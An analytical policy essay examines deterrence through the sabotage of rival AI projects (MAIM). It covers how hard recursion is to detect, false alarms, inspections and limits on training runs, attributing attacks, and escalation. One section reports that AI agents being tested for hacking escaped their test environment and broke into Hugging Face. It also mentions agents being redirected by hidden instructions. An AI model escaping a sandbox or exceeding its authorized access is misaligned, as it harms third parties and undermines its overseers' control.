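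Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line, but it would help only if rivals could tell when it had been crossed. In a post on X quoted in Abecassis's essay for MIRI, Hendrycks predicted that rivals could detect and disrupt a fleet of thousands of AIs doing research.

Abecassis doubts that anyone could identify the moment when AI stops assisting researchers and takes over from them. He expects each new model to speed up research a little more, so a developer could approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. Testing a model when training ends would not settle whether it can reach that point, because developers can make it considerably more capable afterwards with further training and better software around it.

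The companies' own figures from 2026 show that the change is gradual. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing the code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In September, Anthropic said its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern," which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

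All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The companies also have commercial reasons to make their AI look productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public tests, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. A foreign government would have to trust those companies or spy on them.

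If the figures are roughly right, Claude's share of the work rose quickly but did not jump from none to all. A government could set its threshold at 50 or 90 percent, but either number would be arbitrary, and the developer would be the one measuring the share.

The effect on speed may be less gradual. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's bottleneck illustrates Amdahl's law, a computer science rule for how much speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it almost instantly, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

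| Share of research time that AI replaces | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

These shares are not the same as the shares of code written or projects led, because people may spend most of their time on the remaining work. Research also has to wait for experiments to run, which further limits the speed-up. But the table suggests that the most dangerous change comes at the end. A developer could go from 90 to 99 percent by dropping most human reviews, and its research might then go up to ten times faster. Satellite images would not show this change. A rival might notice new models appearing more often, unless the developer stopped releasing them.

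Estimates of how long a recursion would take have moved closer together. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. Abecassis first warned of days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expected months to years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Abecassis later co-wrote with Scher and colleagues, describes a feedback loop on a timescale of months or a few years. But nobody has observed a recursion, so this agreement among forecasters is weak evidence.

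Even if recursive self-improvement takes a year, a rival has less time to respond than it seems. If research goes ten times faster, a project will make two and a half years of ordinary progress in the three months a rival might take to notice it. The rival must then convince its leaders, choose a method and carry out the attack. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. A faster takeoff might catch China unprepared, and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

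### How often an alarm would be false

Even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of the projects a government examines are real bids for superintelligence. Its analysts recognize 90 percent of those, but they also raise the alarm over 10 percent of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
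|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless projects | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms, 95 (about two in three) are false. An official who hears that the analysts are "90 percent accurate" may think that an alarm has a 90 percent chance of being right, when the chance is actually 32 percent.

Reducing false alarms would make the analysts' alarms much more reliable. If they raised the alarm over only 1 percent of harmless projects, about 83 percent of alarms would be correct. Getting better at spotting dangerous projects hardly helps. Even if the analysts recognized 99 percent of them, only about 34 percent of alarms would be correct with no reduction in false alarms.

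A government could also wait for a second warning. If the second warning were as reliable as the first and independent of it, 81 percent of projects with two warnings would be dangerous. But the government would lose time and miss 19 percent of the dangerous projects instead of 10 percent. Two warnings are not independent if both come from the same spy or from analysts who have read each other's reports.

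The more a government would lose by attacking, the more certain it must be that a project is dangerous before an attack is worthwhile. In the earlier model, where *L* is 100 and sabotage has a 60 percent chance of working, attacking a dangerous project saves the rival an average of 60. After one alarm, the project has a 32 percent chance of being dangerous, so an attack saves about 19 on average. The rival would lose 30 by making an ordinary attack, so it waits. After two alarms, the average saving rises to about 49, and the rival attacks.

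The rival loses only 5 from quiet tampering, so one alarm is enough to justify it, even though about two in three of the projects it targeted would be harmless. So the methods MAIM's supporters prefer are the ones governments would most often use by mistake.

Repeated checking makes at least one false alarm very likely. If a government reviews five harmless projects every quarter, and each review has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the project dangerous, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 88 percent. In practice the errors would be related, since analysts who had cleared a project once would probably clear it again.

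These percentages are invented, and the result depends most on the assumption that 5 percent of projects are dangerous. If half were dangerous, the same analysts would be right about nine alarms out of ten. A government that already believes its rival is racing will therefore trust its alarms much more, whether or not that belief is correct.

### Deterrence without a clear line

The threat of sabotage can still deter even when intelligence about a rival's projects is poor. Suppose a developer that makes a bid for superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of setting off an alarm, while one that holds back has a 10 percent chance. Holding back is then much safer, though not completely safe. False alarms mainly harm developers that held back, and if they were common enough, developers would have much less reason to hold back.

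Supporters of MAIM also see advantages in a vague line. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that tax law, unlike most law, avoids loose terms such as "reasonable," and they consider it particularly fragile. When a rule is precise, people know exactly how far they can go. A developer that knew it could automate 89 percent of its research without crossing the line would probably do so, but one that did not know where the line was might stop sooner.

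Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, he thinks gradual pressure can make a vague line clearer, and he expects China to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage.

The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing. NATO can follow a jet on radar, so the uncertainty is about how NATO will respond. With an AI project, the rival may also be unsure what has happened. Gradual pressure helps because a government that starts with mild measures can stop if it learns it was wrong. But repeated small attacks on a harmless project might persuade its owner that restraint won't protect it from attack.

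### Threatening a rival into accepting inspections

Inspectors could reduce both kinds of mistake, but a state that needs inspectors to detect a recursion cannot get them admitted by threatening to punish a recursion, which is Abecassis's circularity objection.

One way out would be to make refusing inspections the red line for sabotage, instead of the recursion itself, because anyone can see a refusal. This works well only if harmless developers rarely refuse. If every dangerous project in the earlier example refused inspections, but so did half the harmless ones, a refusal would raise the chance that a project is dangerous only from 5 percent to about 10 percent.

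Harmless states have reasons to refuse inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree not to arm, when doing so could save them enormous sums. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But information that shows a state is complying may also reveal its weaknesses to an enemy.

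Their mathematical model sets two conditions for an agreement. Monitoring must be thorough enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned (the security requirement). Suppose a rival needs an 80 percent chance of catching a violation, but any monitoring that achieves more than 60 percent would expose the monitored state to attack. No level of monitoring then satisfies both sides, even if both want a deal. In their model, states always reach an agreement when there is no security problem, however tempting it is to cheat.

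Iraq is the most striking example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding weapons also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons program. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, while American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. This misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

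Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without any inspections, because nobody could hide a ship that took years to build. They reached no similar agreement on aircraft, since a factory making airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover how few military supplies it had.

A gigawatt AI datacenter is as hard to hide as a battleship, but its work is as easy to redirect as an aircraft factory's. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states need closer monitoring when cheating could succeed quickly and greatly change the balance of power, and an intelligence recursion might do both. Monitoring is also more dangerous for the datacenter's owner when the site holds other secrets.

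MAIM makes the security requirement harder to meet, because the state asking for access openly reserves the right to sabotage what it inspects. What inspectors learn about a datacenter's cooling and networks may raise *p*, the chance that sabotage works. In the earlier model, an increase from 0.2 to 0.6 would give a rival a reason to attack a dangerous project where it had none before. But the inspectors might also find that the project was harmless, so an honest developer would have to decide whether reassuring its rival was worth revealing how its datacenter is arranged.

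### Monitoring chips and training runs

Scher and colleagues at MIRI presented one of the most detailed plans for verification at a 2026 conference. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover another run of that size. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could make smaller runs dangerous. This restriction addresses Arnold's point about hidden progress, though inspectors would find ideas harder to monitor than chips.

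Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report how each chip was being used.

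An attacker would find much of this information valuable. A complete register of chips would also be a list of targets, and it would undo much of the protection a developer gains by spreading its computing over many sites. A spy posing as an inspector could use physical access to plant something. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider racing toward superintelligence more dangerous.

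*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a narrower agreement, under which the United States and China would declare any very large training run in advance and let a joint technical body monitor it. The agreement would not limit how fast either country developed AI. The body would receive tamper-evident records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

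Even these records would reveal a good deal. To check that a run stayed within its declared size, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use this to work out how quickly a country can gather computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley also warns that a government could store harmless-looking reports and analyze them years later with better AI. Better monitoring technology may therefore make states less willing to accept monitoring.

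He wants monitoring systems to separate whether a state is complying from everything else they collect, and to let the inspected state check what leaves the site. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the 1980s. According to Coe and Vaynman, early American proposals for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but American officials eventually realized they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty relied partly on a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

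A similar device for AI would have to show that a training run stayed within the limits without revealing the model, the data or the layout of the site. Cryptography might make this possible, because it lets someone prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it. Daley cites tests in which researchers measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such methods would withstand a hostile government.

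Politicians would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Khrushchev offered three. Scientists had not calculated either number. The negotiations failed, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests, which were the most likely to need inspectors. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that AI is too general a technology for arms control based on counting and limiting weapons. That is a fair objection to counting capabilities, but a limit on training runs would involve counting chips and operations. Such a limit would become less useful as algorithms improved.

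The timing of detection matters as much as its accuracy. Daley points out that monitors provide no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Monitors would have to receive records during training, and governments would have to agree beforehand on how to challenge a suspicious run.

Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. The side in the lead would have little reason to warn its rivals if it expected to dominate permanently.

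## Attributing an attack on a datacenter

After an attack, the owner of an AI project has to work out whether the damage was deliberate and, if so, who caused it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if the owner never finds out. Wildeford and Delaney disagree, and give the difficulty of attribution as one reason MAIM is weaker than nuclear deterrence.

### The same loss, whoever attacks

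Hendrycks and Khoja hold that a builder loses as much when its project fails, whoever causes the failure. The earlier model supports this view, because the builder's decision doesn't depend on who attacks. In the original example, the builder halts when *p* is above 0.9, even if it can't tell whether the threat comes from Beijing or Moscow.

Attribution matters more to the rival, because *c*, what it loses by attacking, includes any retaliation. Suppose *c* is 30, of which 25 is retaliation. If the builder has only a 40 percent chance of identifying the attacker, the expected retaliation falls to 10 and *c* to 15. The rival then attacks whenever *p* is above 0.15 instead of 0.3, but the builder still halts only when *p* is above 0.9. Anonymity therefore leads to more attacks without making the builder more cautious.

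Being able to deny an attack would help deterrence only where the threat of an effective attack wasn't credible because the attacker feared retaliation. In the earlier table, that was true of the missile strike with a high risk of nuclear war, but a missile strike is the hardest attack to deny.

### How investigators identify an attacker

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual process that reduces uncertainty on three levels, though many people treat it as something investigators either can or can't do. Technical staff work out how the attacker got in. Analysts reconstruct the whole operation and build a profile of the attacker, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, since computer code rarely reveals a motive.

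Much of the technical evidence comes from attackers' habits and mistakes. They reuse code and servers from earlier operations. When the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, its evidence included their working hours, which matched the business day in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. In another case, Spanish slang in spyware suggested that native speakers had written it. A careful attacker can fake working hours and slang, but investigators still use them to check what other evidence suggests.

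The best attributions draw on sources outside the damaged network. In 1998, American officials discovered that foreign spies had been copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, an operation known as Moonlight Maze. The case overwhelmed the FBI at first. In early 1999 the military joined the investigation, which added intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images that might show newly installed equipment at suspect buildings. Investigators eventually attributed the operation to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few governments and no companies can search this widely, so an AI developer would depend on its government to identify a skilled saboteur.

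Physical attacks usually leave less doubt about who was responsible. Rid and Buchanan note that Syria could recognize Israeli jets from the aircraft type and flight path without knowing who the pilots were.

An official accusation can come quickly and still fail to convince people. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures less than four weeks after the company discovered it. According to Edwards and colleagues (2017), experts doubted the accusation until the FBI supplied more evidence. But publishing evidence may expose an intelligence agency's sources and methods.

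Rid and Buchanan warn that the quality of an attribution depends on the time available, and that in a crisis leaders may make political decisions before the attribution is finished. But sabotaging a datacenter leaves the victim's missiles and cyber units intact, so the victim usually has time to investigate before it responds. Victims also investigate more thoroughly when the damage is greater. A government would investigate a wrecked gigawatt campus thoroughly, but a company might not investigate a disappointing training run at all.

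### Sabotage that looks like a technical fault

A saboteur can hide its work among the ordinary failures of training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues want nobody to misread an attack, but a developer that sees only a poor model may not know it was attacked. Early versions of the Stuxnet worm were circulating by November 2005, more than four years before researchers discovered it.

Suppose that 20 percent of training runs give poor results without sabotage, and 80 percent do with it. A developer that initially sees a 10 percent chance of sabotage should raise its estimate to 31 percent after one poor run and 64 percent after two. The rival might have to spoil several runs before the developer was sure of sabotage. Until then, the sabotage would delay the project without discouraging the developer, because a developer that blames its own bugs will keep underestimating *p* and try again.

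A developer that expects sabotage is prone to the opposite mistake. If it starts out thinking sabotage is 50 percent likely, two poor runs raise its estimate to 94 percent, although a developer that isn't being sabotaged would have two poor runs in a row 4 percent of the time. MAIM requires governments to expect sabotage, so it would also make them quicker to mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

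Even when a developer finds proof of an intrusion, the intruder's purpose may be unclear. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a cyberattack that causes a minor power cut. The attack could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident by a spy who was only exploring the network.

### False trails and mistaken blame

A third state might sabotage an American project and make China look responsible. Russia, for example, could slow American AI and set its two stronger competitors against each other. This is hypothetical, but AI could make such a deception easier. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, communication patterns and methods of operation, the habits investigators look for.

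A false trail can fool investigators who don't consider that evidence might be planted. Suppose they think China is three times as likely as Russia to have carried out an attack, then find Chinese phrases in the code. If such phrases would appear in 20 percent of Chinese attacks, but in 60 percent of Russian ones because Russia plants them, the two countries are now equally likely to be responsible. Investigators who assumed that only Chinese hackers would leave Chinese phrases would be almost certain that China was guilty.

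The threat of sabotage by a third state still lowers a dangerous project's chance of success, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. But a state that wants to start a fight has no reason to spare harmless projects, so keeping its projects harmless would not protect a builder from such a state.

Investigators can also blame the wrong party when no one is trying to deceive them. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper in Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs, proposes narrowing the suspects in advance to states with the capacity and incentive to attack. This should reduce false accusations, which can lead to "self-reinforcing animosity between governments." For an attack on a frontier AI project, however, the list would be short and nearly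 always the same. If China and the United States had both announced that they were ready to sabotage dangerous projects, each would be the obvious suspect whenever something went wrong in the other's datacenters.

Mistaken blame also weakens the threat of retaliation. If the United States would punish a guilty China 70 percent of the time and an innocent China 20 percent of the time, attacking raises China's risk of punishment by only 50 percentage points. The penalty would then have to be twice as large to deter China as much as one that was always imposed when China was guilty and never when it was innocent.

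### AI agents acting without orders

Attribution is more confusing when nobody ordered the attack. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July 2026, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to July 9 to 13.

*Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face could not identify the model behind it. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI asked for help revoking stolen Hugging Face credentials found in a separate investigation, and only then realized that its own agents were responsible.

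OpenAI identified the culprit 11 days after the attack began, but took longer to establish the attack's full extent. OpenAI and two outside research groups released reports on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says that one of those groups, METR, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, instead of the one or two previously suspected.

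In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) called the agents' actions an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine the same attack by a Chinese company's model, and wrote, "This would be an international crisis." That is his guess, but a government already expecting Chinese sabotage could easily have mistaken thousands of automated actions against an American AI company for the start of it.

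Perfect technical evidence would not have prevented this mistake, because investigators could have traced the agents to the right company and still wrongly concluded that its government had ordered the attack. The explanation came from OpenAI, which had records of the test and admitted what had happened. A Chinese company might have kept quiet, and American officials might not have believed it if it had spoken up. Edwards and colleagues note that attackers can disguise an attack as an accident or incompetence, so a government has reason to distrust even a truthful claim that an AI system acted alone.

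An opinion article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, proposes hotlines between Washington and Beijing for false alarms caused by AI. A hotline would help once someone knew the truth, but a call on July 16 would probably have produced an honest but mistaken denial, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved. The article also warns that third parties could manipulate AI agents through hidden instructions. The evidence would then point to the agents' owner, even though someone else had directed them.

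Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a victim should punish when a swarm of agents has no clear operator. One answer is to hold a government responsible for any AI system run from its territory. That would encourage governments to make companies contain their agents, but it would also punish some governments for accidents.

### Secret weapons and believable threats

A state that threatens sabotage has to decide how much to reveal about its means. A rival has to know about those means to fear them, but may then be able to counter them. The political scientists Green and Long examine this trade-off in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), for military capabilities that work only if they stay secret. Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), compares the problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet device built to deter an American attack fails because nobody has told the Americans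 about it.

During the 1960s, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it had lost.

Green and Long find that states are more willing to reveal a capability if they can replace it and the rival would struggle to respond. By this standard, a secret software flaw is a poor basis for a threat, because a developer could fix it soon after learning of it and the attacker may struggle to find another. A planted insider is even worse, because a rival that identified the spy would arrest them. A weakness in cooling or power equipment can take months to repair, so the attacker loses less by revealing it. Missiles are the easiest to threaten with, because a rival that knows about them still can't easily stop them. The quiet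 methods that MAIM's supporters prefer are therefore the hardest to turn into a believable threat.

A state can sometimes reveal what it can do without revealing how. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work. The United States apparently did this in the 1980s, when it let Soviet intelligence learn that its stealth aircraft worked but supplied false details about the technology. A state could show a rival some of an AI company's private messages without explaining how it got them. This would prove that it could spy on the company, but not that it could ruin a training run.

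Secrecy can also mislead the state that owns the weapon. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practiced with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players lack clearance for the most secret weapons and have to trust that they will work. Leaders might then overestimate *p* and issue a threat they can't carry out.

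### Deterrence without a known attacker

The MAIM side's claim holds for some functions of deterrence but not for others.

| Function | Does the victim need to know who attacked? |
|---|---|
| Discouraging a bid for superintelligence | No, if the builder expects someone to sabotage it |
| Delaying a bid already under way | No |
| Warning a builder that it has crossed a line | Yes, to know who objects and what would satisfy them |
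| Deterring sabotage by threatening retaliation | Yes |
| Enforcing a promise to leave permitted projects alone | Yes, to know who broke it |

The first two functions make up the simplest form of MAIM. The third matters when states use limited attacks as warnings, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. The last matters to any builder deciding whether restraint will keep its other projects safe.

A saboteur could make the attack serve as a warning by privately admitting to it. The builder would then know whose objection it had to meet, and its government would face less public pressure to retaliate. But any state could claim credit for a rival's failed training run. To be believed, the saboteur might have to reveal a detail that only the attacker could know, which could help the builder prevent the next attack.

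## Escalation after an attack

A government that has identified a saboteur, or thinks it has, may respond in ways that lead to anything from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear war. In the earlier model, these consequences are part of *c*, what the rival loses by attacking. The United States and China have never openly attacked each other's AI projects, so the evidence on escalation comes from surveys, war games and past confrontations over nuclear weapons.

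### Public support for retaliation

Americans seem less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a bombing that does the same harm. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in a survey experiment published in 2019. Slides by Schneider (2018) show nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, each combining a weapon (hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) with a result (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout). The researchers could compare attacks that had the same result but used different weapons, to see whether the weapon itself mattered.

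Kreps and Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online labor market, Mechanical Turk, and described the results for Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. In a scenario where a cyberattack killed thousands of people, 42 percent supported airstrikes in response. Support rose to 55 percent when the attack was conventional and 62 percent when it was nuclear. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may struggle to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of September 11, or may find it less frightening because there are no bombs.

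If the researchers divided people evenly among the nine versions, about 120 read each one, so each percentage could be off by about nine points in either direction. That makes the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks uncertain. Even 42 percent is a lot of support for bombing another country. Officials may be more cautious than the public. Kreps and Schneider report that in crisis war games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to respond with military force.

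Public support for retaliation seems to depend a great deal on whether the attack kills anyone. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks. They found that deadly cyberattacks increase demand for military retaliation, and that anger drives this demand. Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans' preferred response also depends on how much harm the attack does and who carried it out, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022).

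A cyberattack on a remote datacenter would probably kill few or no people, so these surveys suggest that the public would not demand much retaliation. But respondents were not told that the attack might leave their country permanently at a rival's mercy. A president who believed that superintelligence would decide the nation's survival might regard a ruined training run as closer to an attack on the nuclear arsenal than to a power cut. The public might not hear about the sabotage, in which case a few officials would choose the response.

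### Cyberattacks in calm and in crisis

States have often answered cyberattacks with more cyberattacks. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with missiles, but American officials blamed it for attacks on the websites of American banks in the years that followed, and for malware that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond without military force.

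Healey and Jervis (2020) think the effect of cyberattacks depends on how tense relations already are. In relatively peaceful times, cyberattacks can release pressure, because governments can use them to hurt each other without killing anyone. But a cyberattack can also start a crisis, or do so much damage that the victim responds with conventional weapons. When war already seems close, cyberattacks can make it more likely. Each government then has reason to use its cyberweapons early, while they still work, and to see the other's intrusions as preparation for an attack.

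This is a problem for MAIM because a government is most likely to sabotage a rival's project when it is most afraid of the rival, while the surveys and past cases mostly concern calmer times. Delaney also points out that attacks on American AI datacenters would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. The covert sabotage that seems safest in peacetime might then be part of a wider war.

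Small risks add up even in peacetime. If each act of quiet tampering has an independent 1 percent chance of leading to a military clash, and a missile strike has a 30 percent chance, then 36 acts of tampering carry about the same total risk as one strike. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, notes that governments may think less is at stake in carrying out or suffering cyberattacks, because these usually destroy less. A rival could therefore carry out 36 acts of tampering without ever deciding to take a large risk.

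### Nuclear threats against non-nuclear attacks

The United States has said that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances" but said that these could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. Its examples included attacks on civilian populations, infrastructure, nuclear forces, and nuclear command or warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review was more restrictive. It said that the fundamental role of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, but kept them as a deterrent to a narrow range of other attacks with very serious effects.

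Neither review mentioned AI training. A gigawatt datacenter campus might count as civilian infrastructure, but losing one company's training run would be very different from a nationwide blackout. NATO's position is also vague. The European Leadership Network, a security research group, notes that a cyberattack on one member can trigger the alliance's promise of collective defense, but that NATO seems not to have seriously discussed how severe the attack would have to be.

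China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and repeated this in a 2025 policy paper on arms control. That promise rules out a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on a datacenter. But the Pentagon judged in its 2023 report on China's military that Chinese strategy probably allows for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatens China's nuclear forces or has effects comparable to those of a nuclear strike. An American president planning to bomb a Chinese AI campus would have to consider that possibility, particularly if the campus also served the military.

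Wildeford and Delaney's alternative to MAIM depends on the threat of massive retaliation. Kreps and Schneider doubted that such a threat would be credible against cyberattacks, because their research suggested that Americans would consider a nuclear response excessive.

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned of a commitment trap, in which a government that has said it might respond to a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons may feel that it has to use them to protect its reputation. The trap would be less of a problem for quiet sabotage, since a government that has not publicly acknowledged an attack is not publicly committed to responding.

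### Datacenters with several uses

A large datacenter can train a frontier model, handle hospital records and run military software at the same time. The American armed forces buy computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all have large civilian businesses. An attacker may want to stop only the training run, but the victim sees everything that has stopped working. Delaney expects that an attack could therefore seem more escalatory than the attacker intended.

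The most dangerous misunderstanding would involve nuclear weapons. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under cyberattack. It could mistake spying for an attack, find malware that had spread to its nuclear systems by accident, or blame its opponent for something a third party did. MAIM involves all three risks, because it requires constant spying on datacenters, uses malware against them and gives several states a reason to attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines the first risk in a crisis between the United States and China. An intruder who only wants information often needs the same access as one preparing to do damage, so the victim has to guess the intruder's purpose.

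The same damage can point to limited sabotage or to the start of a war, depending on the circumstances. Suppose that a Chinese cyberattack shuts down an American campus that trains a frontier model and also runs military logistics software. Suppose also that an attack meant to open a war would disable that software 90 percent of the time, while an attack aimed only at the AI project would disable it 30 percent of the time, because the two share power and cooling. If American officials initially see a 2 percent chance that China is starting a war, the loss of the software should raise their estimate to about 6 percent. If the attack comes during a crisis over Taiwan and they start at 40 percent, their estimate should rise to 67 percent, which makes war the more likely explanation.

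If the military software ran at another site, perhaps only 3 percent of attacks on the AI project would disable that software. American officials who saw the software still working could lower their estimate from 40 percent to about 6 percent. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why separate sites would help both governments. The attacker could more easily show that its aims were limited, and the victim would be less likely to prepare for a war the attacker did not intend.

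Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building datacenters in remote places. Fewer people would then die in a fire or explosion, so the public would probably be less angry, if the findings of Shandler and colleagues apply. But moving a datacenter without changing what it runs does little to make an attack easier to understand.

### The attacks on China's nuclear program that never came

Twice in the 1960s, a superpower considered destroying China's nuclear program and decided against it. In July 1963, President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials then studied a conventional air attack, sabotage by agents inside China, and a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Strategists now discuss roughly the same methods for use against AI projects.

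Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that attacking China's nuclear facilities would not be worth the risk. China's first weapons would be few and crude, and the United States could deter China from using them, as it deterred the Soviet Union. An attack would probably gain only a few years, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. American analysts also expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid on the suspected plutonium plant might not have delayed the test.

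On September 15, 1964, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open the possibility of joint action with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador told the White House later that month that he considered a Chinese bomb unimportant. China tested one on October 16.

By 1969 Soviet leaders felt threatened by China. In March, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and dozens died. In August a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Nixon administration signaled that it would disapprove, partly because Nixon did not want the Soviet Union to crush China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the defense minister had favored a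 nuclear attack but that other leaders feared a long war against a country as populous as China.

Moscow also had less reason to attack once its threats had led China to negotiate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began on October 20. But the threats nearly had a worse result, because Chinese leaders suspected the talks might be cover for a surprise attack. They left Beijing and put their forces on alert two days before the talks began.

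Leaders in both cases held back because they thought they could live with a nuclear-armed China. Fearon argues similarly that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence. A leader who agrees with him has the same reason to wait that Johnson had, unlike one who expects superintelligence to defeat every deterrent, a fear that neither Johnson nor the Soviet leadership faced. The 1969 case gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support because the threat of attack led to talks, but China's alert shows that the same threat could have started the war it was meant to avoid.

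Several states have suffered attacks on their nuclear facilities without responding with a larger war. Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, did not strike back when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Syria did not retaliate when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007. Israel kept silent about the raid for years, which made it easier for Syria's president to pretend that nothing important had happened. After the United States bombed Fordow in June 2025, Iran warned of its response before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within about a day, but American and Israeli bombers attacked Iran again in 2026.

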